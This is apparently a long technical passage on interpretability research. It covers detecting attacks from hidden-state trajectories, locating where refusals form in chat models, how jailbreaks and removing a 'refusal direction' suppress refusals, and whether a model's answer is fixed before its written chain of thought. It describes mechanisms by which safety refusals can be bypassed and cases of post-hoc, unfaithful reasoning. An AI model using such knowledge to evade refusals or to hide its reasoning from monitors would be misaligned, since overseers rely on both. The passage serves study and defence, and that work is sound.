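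To find out what a trajectory detector responds to, one can insert different sentences at the same place in the same question and keep the number of tokens equal:

| Inserted text | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| A neutral sentence that names no answer option | Any extra text triggers the detector |
| A harmless sentence that mentions the wrong option | Naming an answer is enough |
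| The words of the attack in random order | The vocabulary is enough, without a usable instruction |
| A warning that quotes the attack | The detector can't separate discussing an attack from making one |
| An attack that demands the correct option | The detector responds to the instruction even when the answer stays correct |

The AUROC should then compare the real attack with each harmless control as well as with the untouched prompts. If the detector scores 1.00 against untouched prompts but 0.55 against sentences that mention the wrong option, it mostly detects the mention. The SRM needs the same test, because its perfect scores could also come from the inserted sentence.

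Finally, the test data should include kinds of prompts that the detector hasn't encountered. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Standard cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than holding out entire datasets. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the probes could easily have learned the style of a dataset instead of the features of an attack.

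An outlier detector fitted to clean prompts can't learn that shortcut, but it has a related weakness. Belrose and colleagues tested each task separately, so "normal" meant another question in the same format. In a system that handles many kinds of requests, a harmless request in an unfamiliar format may look as unusual as an attack. Adding more kinds of clean prompts would reduce these false alarms, but it would also make some attacks harder to detect because a wider range of trajectories would count as normal.

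## Finding where a refusal forms

Chat models usually begin refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Researchers can therefore use a lens to track a refusal through the layers by comparing how probable these openings are with how probable openings like "Sure" are. In Llama-2-7B-chat, refusal words become readable around the middle of the model's 32 layers, but classifiers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones well before that. The model may therefore begin to process a harmful request differently many layers before a refusal becomes readable.

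### Measuring the refusal margin

The measurement compares two sets of words at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply:

1. Collect the model's replies to requests that play no part in the later test, and record how its refusals and its ordinary answers begin. Use these openings to fix a list of refusal words and a list of compliance words.
2. Choose three groups of test requests: harmful, harmless and borderline. Borderline requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.
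3. Put each request in the model's chat template and decode the last prompt token's hidden state after every layer.
4. At each layer, add up the probabilities of the words in each list and compute the margin.
5. Let the model finish its reply, judge whether it refused, and average the margins separately for refused and answered requests in each group.

If R is the set of refusal words and C the set of compliance words, the margin at layer ℓ is

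mₗ = ln Σ pₗ(v) over v in R − ln Σ pₗ(v) over v in C

A positive value favors refusal. As with any margin, the combined probability of the two lists belongs next to it.

The borderline group helps rule out a lens that reacts only to alarming vocabulary, and so do matched pairs. He, Xu and colleagues (2024) made such pairs in *JailbreakLens* by using GPT-4 to turn each harmful request into a safe one on the same subject. For example, "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information".

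Step 5 requires a person or another model to judge the whole reply. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* that searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot" gave very inaccurate labels, because a model may apologize and then do what the user asked.

The following margins are invented:

| Layer | Harmful, refused | Borderline, answered | Harmless, answered |
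|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| 14 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 18 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.9 |
| 22 | 2.6 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| 32 | 5.2 | −3.1 | −4.8 |

Among these layers, refusal words first lead on harmful requests at layer 18. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is 0.8 at layer 14 but doesn't reach half its final size of 10 until layer 22. Any of these three layers could reasonably be called the place where the refusal forms, so researchers should choose a definition before measuring.

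For the borderline requests, the lens readout briefly favors refusal at layer 18. Later layers may have suppressed a real tendency to refuse, or the lens may have picked up an association with a word like "kill". Testing the same word in a plainly innocent sentence would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How the word list changes the result

The words to track depend on the model. The words that He and colleagues found to best match the difference between safe and harmful requests were "Sure" and "Sorry" for Llama-2-7B, but "Title" and "Unfortunately" for Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama. A list written for one of these models could miss much of what happens in the other.

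Refusals also vary less than answers. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 at the start of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", which averages 0.26. A short compliance list will therefore miss more probability than a short refusal list, which biases the margin toward refusal.

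The token "I" is an ambiguous sign of refusal because "I'd be happy to help" also starts with it, but leaving it out discards nearly all the evidence of a refusal in this model. One solution is to append the model's "I" to the prompt and compare the probabilities of "cannot" and "'d" as the next token. This measures a slightly later moment, after the model has produced the first word.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested how much the choice of list matters for the final output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their score averages the ten highest logits in each list and subtracts the refusal average from the compliance average, so a positive value favors compliance. They computed it at the last prompt token for 60 harmful prompts:

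| Word lists | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original (26 refusal and 21 compliance entries) | +1.55 |
| More refusal words | −0.43 |
| More compliance words | +4.00 |
| Five entries in total | −2.61 |

The model and prompts were the same in every row, so the sign of the score depends on the list. Few of the attacks in this test succeeded, so the positive score in the first row doesn't indicate that the model was about to comply. The average score over the whole reply still separated successful from failed attacks about equally well with every list (AUROC 0.964 to 0.989). These figures are imprecise because there were few successes, but they suggest that comparing groups of prompts under one list is safer than interpreting the sign.

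Park and colleagues split each phrase into tokens and add all the tokens to the list, regardless of order, which they acknowledge can bring in digits and common word fragments. The word "can" appears in both "I can't" and "You can", so depending on the tokenizer it may count toward both refusal and compliance. When reading at the last prompt token, it is cleaner to include only tokens that could begin a reply.

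### Templates, reasoning models and languages

A chat template adds special tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) shows that these tokens affect refusal, so a researcher who leaves out the template is studying a model that refuses less often. Without the tokens, the share of harmful instructions refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

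The template also affects which token position to read. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures refusal in the hidden state of the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B, but of the fifth token from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama position may suit a method that looks for a direction in the hidden state, but it suits a lens less well because the next token is still part of the template. A lens is therefore unlikely to show the first word of a refusal there.

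For reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the comparison makes more sense at the first token of the answer than at the first token of the reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) examines one such model with the logit lens and finds that "Okay" and similar words dominate the predictions in the last layers even when the model later refuses. In the example it reports, "Okay" has a probability of 0.55 at layer 32, but the word begins the reasoning and does not signal agreement.

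An English list misses a Spanish refusal that begins "Lo siento". Translating the list may not be enough, because a middle layer's readout may be in a different language from the prompt. For example, Zhou and colleagues found the Italian word "quelle" among the middle-layer readings of a base Llama model. If a model's middle layers favored "sorry" and its last layers favored "Lo siento", the refusal would seem to disappear when scored with an English list and to form very late when scored with a Spanish one. Scoring both lists separately at every layer would reveal the switch from English to Spanish.

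Park and colleagues used only English word lists and suggest writing new ones for other languages. The earlier work on refusal directions has a similar limit. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that researchers first demonstrated the effect in English. The layer numbers in the rest of this section come from English prompts and may not hold for other languages.

### The three-stage account

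In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed that refusal develops in three stages. Early layers distinguish harmful from harmless requests, middle layers associate them with negative or positive words, and late layers turn these associations into the opening of a reply. They studied models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

For the first stage, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state at each layer. Accuracy exceeded 95% after the first few layers. It was about as high for base models, which have had no safety training, so the researchers concluded that models learn to recognize harmful requests during pretraining.

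Differences in style between the harmful and harmless requests may have made the classifiers more accurate. The harmful requests came from three published safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. He and colleagues used their matched pairs to test probes on Llama-2-7B, which approached 99% accuracy only around layer 10. The two studies used somewhat different probes, so the delay doesn't measure the effect of style precisely, but it is a reason to doubt that the first few layers already represent harm itself.

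Zhou and colleagues also take their classifiers' near-chance accuracy before the first layer as evidence against overfitting. With a chat template, however, every prompt ends in the same token. Before any attention, that token's vector is identical for all prompts, so no classifier could do better than chance.

For the second stage, they applied the logit lens. The first few layers of Llama-2-7B-chat gave meaningless words. Words with a positive or negative tone typically appeared at layers 16 to 24, and the opening words of the reply gradually replaced them. The base model did not show this split in tone and favored formatting words such as "answer" for both safe and harmful requests. He et al. similarly found that in Llama-2-7B, "Sure" became likely at around layer 18 for safe requests, while refusal words became likely for harmful ones.

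The boundary between the second and third stages is vague because "Sorry" both has a negative tone and opens a refusal. Zhou and colleagues call the middle-layer words "emotion guesses", but this term describes the vocabulary and is not evidence of emotion.

To compare models, they measured how consistently a layer gives the same top words for different harmful requests. For N requests, let f(t) be the number for which token t is among the lens's top k words. The consistency is the average of f(t)/N over the k most frequent tokens. Suppose k is 2 and, of 100 requests, "sorry" is in the top two for 90 and "unfortunately" for 70. The consistency is then (0.9 + 0.7)/2, or 0.8.

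With k = 5 and an average over eight middle layers, the score was 0.81 for Llama-2-13B-chat and 0.25 for Vicuna-7B. Across seven models, the score correlated at −0.81 with the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so the more consistent models tended to be harder to attack. But seven models is a small sample, and the score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a layer that always favored the same punctuation marks would also score high.

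The researchers also tested the account with activation patching. While the model produced the first token of its reply to a harmful request, they replaced one middle-layer hidden state with one from a harmless request. The share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose from 0.2% to 23.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0% to 1.7% for Llama-2-7B-chat. The hidden state at that depth evidently affects whether the model refuses. However, the replacement state probably already favored a compliant opening, so the test shows little about how recognition in the early layers turns into refusal words later.

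### Do jailbreaks hide harm from the early layers?

Zhou et al. concluded that jailbreaks leave the early recognition of harm intact and disrupt the middle stage. He et al. found that most of the seven types of jailbreak they tested did disrupt early recognition, since their probes rated those prompts as safe in roughly the first ten layers.

The difference may come from how the researchers trained the classifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on labeled examples of harmful requests, harmless requests and jailbreaks. Such a classifier can learn the unusual format of a jailbreak, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model recognizes the request inside as harmful. *JailbreakLens* trained its probes only on plain harmful and safe requests. These probes test recognition more directly, but their results may be unreliable on jailbreaks, which are often much longer than the requests used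 in training.

A fairer comparison would put both harmful and harmless requests into each jailbreak format. If a probe trained on other formats could still separate the two, the early layers would contain information about harm that persists despite the jailbreak format.

### Heads, MLP layers and transplanted weights

To find out which parts of the model make refusal words likely, He and colleagues used direct logit attribution. They gave each component a refusal score:

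score = (its contribution to the logit of the refusal word) − (its contribution to the logit of the affirmative word)

In Llama-2-7B, head 14 in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and head 4 in layer 26 most to affirmation. The MLP, the small network in each layer, had its largest effect in layer 22, where it favored affirmation. Decoded on its own, the refusal head produced tokens such as "sorry" for harmful requests and "Hello" or "welcome" for safe ones. The same heads stood out in Vicuna-7B, even though it used different words to refuse and affirm.

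The researchers conclude that all the jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal and strengthened the affirmative one, but their figures for Llama-2-7B don't fully support this. The refusal head's scores are scaled so that its average for plain harmful requests is 1, and two of the seven jailbreak types left it at 0.9997. In both cases the affirmation head's score rose to about 0.98, close to its level on safe requests. A model can therefore comply while its main refusal head is fully active, because other components outweigh it.

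Direct attribution credits only the components that write the refusal word. An earlier component that activates the head in layer 21 would score near zero if its own output didn't resemble "Sorry".

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used a method that can detect such indirect effects. They copied selected weights from a model with safety training into a matching model without it and counted how many more harmful requests the second model refused. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen2 (28 layers) and one on Llama-3.1 (32 layers), and tested them on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

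In a test of 100 harmful prompts on the Qwen2 pair, copying all MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all attention weights restored 8. The MLP weights also caused 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. The comparison somewhat favors the MLPs, because they have several times as many weights as attention in these models.

The researchers then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. They report that layers 8 to 11 ranked as the most useful block in all six of their searches, which covered two model pairs and three sets of prompts. This result is weaker than it sounds, because in two of the searches several blocks tied on refusals and the number of other safe answers broke the tie. The block's best result for the Llama pair was only 2 refusals out of 30. On the 100 prompts for the Qwen2 pair, copying the block led to 13 refusals and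 copying layers 20 to 23 led to 11, a difference that could easily be chance.

Larger transplants, which included attention, also had different results for the two pairs. On one set of 30 prompts, transplanting the first half of the Qwen2 model restored 8 refusals and transplanting the second half restored 9. For the Llama pair, the first half restored 18 and the second half none. The evidence that the MLPs play a major role is therefore stronger than the evidence for one particular range of layers.

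Each block's contribution also depends on which others are present. When Zong and colleagues added the blocks one at a time to the Qwen2 model, refusals on the 100 harmful prompts peaked at 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with all seven. We therefore can't assign a fixed share of the refusal to any one block.

Layers 8 to 11 come well before the heads that write refusal words in Llama-2-7B. The models differ, so the layer numbers aren't directly comparable, but both results could be right if earlier MLPs prepare a signal that later heads convert into words.

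### The refusal direction

Such a signal could be a direction in the residual stream that doesn't resemble any word. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At a given layer and token position, the candidate direction is a difference of two averages:

r = (average hidden state for harmful requests) − (average hidden state for harmless requests)

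The projection of a new hidden state onto r measures how far the state lies in the harmful direction. The researchers found that removing this component from the residual stream suppressed refusals and that adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

An invented example shows how a model can be set to refuse while the lens shows no sign of it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and, ignoring normalization, the refusal margin equals the second entry. At layer 12, harmful requests have the state (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the lens gives a margin of 1 for both. The direction r is (2, 0), and the projections onto it are 3 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, which separates the two. Suppose a later layer subtracts 2 from the first entry, doubles the result and adds it to the second entry. The margin becomes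 3 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The lens can read the refusal only after that layer, although the information that determined it was already present at layer 12.

The example doesn't show whether the first entry represents a decision to refuse or the recognition of harm that leads to one. The difference between harmful and harmless requests can't separate the two, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead takes the difference between refused and answered requests. This is closer to the refusal behavior, but it still mixes the decision to refuse with the recognition of harm when most refused requests are harmful.

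*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by token position. Hidden states clustered by whether the instruction was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model refused at the last token of the template. Pushing the hidden states along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could cause refusals, but the two directions had opposite effects on the reply in a task designed to distinguish them. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which a refusal margin wouldn't show.

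Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks a capability or the request is unclear, and finds a distinct direction for each. However, steering the model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The different kinds of refusal are hard to tell apart with a lens, because "I can't open that link" and "I can't help with that" begin with the same words.

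### Following a refusal over time

So far, depth has meant the number of layers at one token. A refusal also develops from one token of the reply to the next.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applies the logit lens to 17 refusals that all begin "I'm sorry, but I". Where the model predicts "sorry", that word first becomes the top-ranked token at layer 22 or 23. Four tokens later, the model predicts the word that states the refusal, such as "cannot". In nine of the ten cases shown in detail, this word first reaches the top rank between layers 19 and 27. By then the apology is part of the input, so the reading reflects both the original request and the model's own words.

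Park and colleagues track only the final output, which corresponds to the last layer of a lens, over the whole reply. Their method, which they call temporal logit observability, requires no access to hidden states. It requires the full logits, however, because the 20 most likely tokens rarely include enough of the listed words. They ran three types of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 60 harmful prompts for each pairing of jailbreak and model. Of the 720 attacks, 285 succeeded.

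The scores of successful and failed attacks separated within the first five tokens, with a Cohen's d above 1.0. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread within the groups:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If successful attacks averaged 0.6 and failed ones −0.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group, d would be 1.0. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect, but the groups would still overlap. For bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a d of 1.0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, so if we picked one successful and one failed attack at random, the failed one would score higher about a quarter of the time. This is close to the AUROC of 0.771 that Park and colleagues report for the average score over five tokens.

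A refusal-keyword baseline reached 0.748, so the gain is small. The pooled figure also combines very different results across conditions. The AUROC was 0.964 for one type of attack on Llama but between 0.52 and 0.63 for all three types on Qwen.

Park and colleagues tested whether their score reflects what happens inside the models by comparing it with the projection onto a refusal direction at about half the model's depth. Their score rises with compliance and the projection rises with refusal, so the correlation should be negative, and it was in 10 of the 12 conditions. It was between −0.70 and −0.79 for Llama, but some of the others were weak, such as −0.14 and −0.17 for two attacks on Mistral. The two exceptions were attacks on Qwen, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.17. Park and colleagues attribute these exceptions to their fixed word list. They built the refusal direction from harmful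 and harmless prompts and acknowledge that it may partly track harmfulness.

On Llama, the score tended to change one token before the projection did. Park and colleagues suggest that each new token becomes input for the next step and shifts the hidden state there. The output can't change before the hidden state within a single step, because the model computes the output from the hidden state.

They also tried stopping any reply whose score had not fallen below zero within the first five tokens. This reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no replies to plain harmless requests. As stated, the rule allows a harmless reply only if its score also falls below zero, so a negative score can't simply mean refusal. When the researchers put harmless requests into the format of an attack, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0% of the replies.

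A model can also start to refuse and then comply. He et al. describe replies that begin with an apology and later give the harmful content. In one such case, the refusal head was active for the first few tokens and then faded. A margin measured at the last prompt token would correctly predict the apology but not the harmful content that follows.

### What "where" can mean

For Llama-2-7B-chat alone, estimates of where a refusal forms range from the first few layers, where a classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests, to layer 21, where the strongest refusal head writes its output. These results are compatible because the two kinds of request become distinguishable before the model turns that difference into a word.

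A refusal margin supports a narrow claim, such as "at the last prompt token, the logit lens first scores these refusal words above these compliance words at layer 18". It doesn't show that layer 18 computes the refusal, that earlier layers are neutral, or that the refusal is determined at a single layer. Even transplanting the weights shows only that certain parts are enough to restore some refusals in another model, and other parts might do the same.

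The margin and a harmfulness probe are more informative together than either is alone. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model and it begins to answer harmful requests. If a probe trained on matched pairs still separates harmful from harmless requests but the margin no longer rises in the later layers, the fine-tuning has probably weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If the probe also fails, and retraining it on the new model does not help, the model may no longer represent the difference in a form that simple classifiers can find.

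## Checking whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check it for faulty logic or harmful intentions, but this is of little use if the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. A lens can partly test whether it does, because a model's hidden states at the question can't depend on words it hasn't written yet. In one small chat model, the final answer could usually be read from these states when the question asked for a single fact. However, other experiments show that an answer readable this early can still change, and that models need their written steps for some kinds of problem.

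### Three claims that need different tests

Saying that a model "already knew" its answer can mean three things:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The answer is readable before the reasoning | Look for it in the hidden states of the question |
| The answer is fixed by then | Let the model reason many times and count how often the answer changes |
| The written reasoning plays no part | Remove the reasoning, or replace it with reasoning that leads to another answer |

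An answer can be fixed before the reasoning is written even if it can't be read from the hidden states. Suppose a model can multiply 17 by 24 only by writing out the steps, but always gets them right. It will answer 408 every time, yet the question's hidden states don't contain 408, because the model computes it only in the written steps. It's also possible to read an answer from the hidden states that the model then abandons as it reasons.

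The third claim is the hardest to establish. If a model gives the same answer without its written reasoning, it didn't need that reasoning, but it may still rely on it when it is there. For example, a model might work out a sum internally, write out the same calculation, and then copy the result from the text. Removing the text would not change the answer, but inserting a mistake into it would.

### Searching the question for the answer

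A lens can test the first claim as follows:

1. Put the question in the model's chat template, ask for step-by-step reasoning, and let the model write its full response.
2. Take the final answer from the response, and keep the question only if the answer is a single token.
3. Decode the hidden states of all tokens before the first token of the reasoning, at every layer.
4. Record whether the answer ranks first at any of these layers and tokens.
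5. Run the same search for a plausible wrong answer of the same kind, such as Lisbon instead of Madrid.
6. Compare how often the two searches succeed over many questions of one type.

The response only supplies the word to look for. The search needs the wrong answer as a baseline because, with a 30-token question and a 34-layer model, a word has 1,020 chances to rank first by accident, one for each token at each layer.

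Zahedi and colleagues ran this search on Gemma-3-4B-it with 400 questions, 100 of each of four types, and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. The last two columns show how often each lens ranked the answer first somewhere before the reasoning:

| Type | Task | Correct answers | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Recall one fact, such as a country's capital | 80 | 89% | 92% |
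| Multi-hop | Combine two facts, such as where a celebrity was born and that country's currency | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Serial | Make several deductions or follow a changing situation | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Ordering | Arrange objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

For the first three types, the wrong answer came first at most 5% of the time, so the lenses were reading the particular answer and not just the kind of word that would fit. One question asks for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, before the model has written "Australia", the Jacobian lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 and the logit lens does so from layer 27. The Opera House is in Sydney, so the lenses can't simply be reading the landmark's own city.

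The choice of lens made little difference. When the answer was readable, it first appeared at a median layer of 24 with the Jacobian lens and 25 or 26 with the logit lens. The gap between 39% and 43% on multi-hop questions comes from only two questions.

On ordering puzzles, a wrong answer came first in 16–20% of cases, more often than the right one. This is about what chance would produce, because the question names every candidate, and when there were several wrong ones, the researchers scored whichever the lens ranked highest. Suppose a puzzle has five objects and each has an independent 5% chance of coming first somewhere. The right answer would then come first 5% of the time, and at least one of the four wrong ones would do so 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, of the time. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model seems to work out the order while it writes. That fits the result, but the model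 could also hold a partial solution in a form the lens can't read.

A model doesn't always compute two steps to answer a question that in principle requires two facts. In a separate test with questions about world cities, the Jacobian lens showed the capital at the same layer as the country, or at an earlier one, in 77% of cases, as if the model had memorized a direct link between the city and the capital. Some of the multi-hop answers that were readable early may have come from shortcuts like this.

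The control can also fail on true-or-false questions, which are part of the serial group. If a model answers "True" too often, the questions it gets right will mostly be ones where "True" is correct. A lens with a constant bias toward "True" would then appear to decode the answer, while the control word "False" would rarely appear. Reporting results separately for each answer would reveal this bias.

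The study covers one model with four billion parameters, one prompt format per task and single-token answers. It also leaves out every question the model got wrong, so the percentages don't apply to all questions. Of the 100 multi-hop questions, the Jacobian lens found a correct answer early in about 19. The wrong answers may matter more for safety, because an auditor would most want to catch a model that settles on a false answer and then writes a justification for it. Zahedi and colleagues made edits for the two-step questions about Dallas but not in this experiment, so these results don't show that the model uses the early answer.

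### Predicting the answer with a probe

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict the answer a model would give, whether or not it was correct. They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a set of clues about an ordering, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

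Every prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the hidden state at the final colon. At each layer, they computed the probe as they would a refusal direction, by subtracting the average state before a final "no" from the average state before a final "yes". They scored each new hidden state by its cosine similarity with this direction. They built the probes from 500 questions per task and tested them on another 500.

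The table gives the range over the five models. The last two columns come from 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. In one test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in the other they replaced it with a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, false reasoning |
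|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes track the model's answer and not just the truth. Gemma 2 2B judged 77.2% of the anachronism questions correctly. A probe that detected real anachronisms perfectly, but carried no information about the model's mistakes, would have an AUROC of about 0.77 if the mistakes were spread evenly over both answers. The actual figure was 0.997, so the hidden state must also predict most of the mistakes. (Each AUROC comes from the best layer on the test questions, which makes it slightly optimistic.)

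The anachronism results show that the three claims don't always hold together. The final answer was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning, and the models rarely changed it when the reasoning was missing. Yet false reasoning overturned it more than half the time in every model. On social questions, the answer was equally predictable but much harder to overturn, so predictability doesn't indicate how easily an answer can be changed.

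Logical deduction shows the opposite mismatch. The two smaller Qwen models changed none of their answers in 50 tests when their reasoning was removed, although their probes reached only 0.71 and 0.69. A linear probe at one token can miss information that the model has. In the removal test, the model also processes the words "So the best answer is:" before it answers, which adds computation that had not yet happened at the earlier colon, where the probe is applied.

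### What steering changes

To test whether the directions affect the answer, Cox and colleagues added them to the hidden states while the model wrote its response, a method called steering. Pushing toward the opposite answer often flipped the model's answer. In every model and task, this worked better than pushing equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the first. Random pushes also changed answers, and at high strength they changed about half, which is the rate guessing would produce on a yes-or-no task.

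Steering also changed the reasoning. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being steered toward. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues see such cases as evidence that the direction represents an answer, because the model either produces false support for that answer or gives it despite having written correct premises that contradict it.

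This evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify a random sample of 200 wrong responses that steering produced. It classified 47 as having false premises and a valid conclusion, 40 as having true premises and an invalid conclusion, and 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Those 108 could mean that steering had damaged the model. The researchers also steered at every token of the response, including the final answer, so some of the effect may come from biasing the choice of the last word. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate this bias from the effect on the reasoning.

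### Why the words were concepts and not labels

Cox and colleagues also multiplied each probe direction by the unembedding and listed the highest-scoring words. This applies the last step of the logit lens to a difference between averages instead of the hidden state for one question. Many were meaningless fragments, but others clearly fitted the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, "contradictory" for statements that break the clues, and "unacceptable" for bad behavior. Labels such as "yes" or "A" did not stand out.

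The letters are absent partly because the researchers randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to options A and B, so any trace of a letter should cancel out in the averages. The word after the colon also starts the reasoning, so the model does not have to prepare a label there. A concept like "impossible" is enough to determine the label later.

This helps to reconcile the probe results with those of Zahedi and colleagues. Both studies find early answers to questions that rely on recall or a quick judgment, but their results seem to conflict on BIG-Bench ordering puzzles. The lens found the right object no more often than the wrong ones, while the probes did clearly better than chance. But the lens test required one exact word to rank above the rest of the vocabulary, whereas the probe only had to detect a tendency toward "yes" or "no" after training on 500 examples. If the hidden state favored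 "contradictory", a search for "no" would miss it. For yes-or-no tasks, I would also search for a list of related words, chosen using a separate set of questions.

GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in the probe study that had been trained to reason at length, gave weaker results. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for anachronisms but considerably lower than in the other models on the remaining tasks. Steering flipped barely more answers than a random push did, even for anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine more of their answer in the written text. Given the steering result, the high AUROC for anachronisms supports only the claim that the probe could read the answer.

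### Tracking the answer step by step

The answer may also become readable partway through the reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They split each response into steps, mostly at sentence and line breaks, and applied the logit lens at the end of each step. If the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to that answer. They then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

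Their main measure is the share of steps on which these two indicators agree:

agreement = (steps where both are positive + steps where both are negative) / all steps

Suppose a response has six steps. The lens assigns the answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the text first states the answer in step 6. The indicators agree only at steps 1 and 6, so the agreement is 2/6, or 0.33. The lens probability passes the threshold four steps before the text states the answer.

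The average agreement over all models and benchmarks was 0.619. Differences between benchmarks were larger than those between models, whose averages ranged from 0.50 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging the nine models gives these figures for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Task | Average agreement | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Finding a path through a graph | 0.27 | 0.04–0.37 |
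| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.52 | 0.13–0.92 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.53–0.74 |
| PrOntoQA | Symbolic logic | 0.68 | 0.50–0.91 |
| BBH Logical Deduction | Ordering puzzles | 0.72 | 0.49–0.87 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | Following swaps | 0.75 | 0.51–0.90 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.70–0.81 |

A high value doesn't necessarily mean that the text accurately reflects the model's progress. The measure is based on whether the correct answer appears, so if a model gets a question wrong, that answer may appear in neither the lens output nor the text, and the two would count as agreeing at every step. This could partly explain why the hardest science questions have the highest average. In a separate test on 40 of them, Llama 3.1 8B initially got none right.

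The MMLU-Pro figures are also hard to believe. Four models score about 0.9 and the other five between 0.13 and 0.25, with Qwen2.5 scoring 0.90 at 7B, 0.19 at 14B and 0.90 at 32B. I suspect a problem with the measurement, possibly in searching the text for single-letter answers. The study doesn't run the same measurement for a plausible wrong answer, so its results are harder to interpret than those from the search by Zahedi and colleagues.

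A lens can also detect an answer late. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B derives a lower bound of 16 in the second step of a mathematics problem, but the lens gives the answer, 16, a probability of 0.00 at that step. The probability is 1.00 in the next step, where the model writes that the minimum is 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect when a model is about to state an answer, not when it has solved the problem.

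### The check against Patchscopes

To test the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. Patchscopes decodes a hidden state by inserting it into a different prompt. A researcher might write a prompt that makes the model repeat words, such as "red → red; seven → seven; x →". While the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces the hidden state at "x" with the one to be decoded. The later layers then process the inserted state, and the reading is whatever the model writes next.

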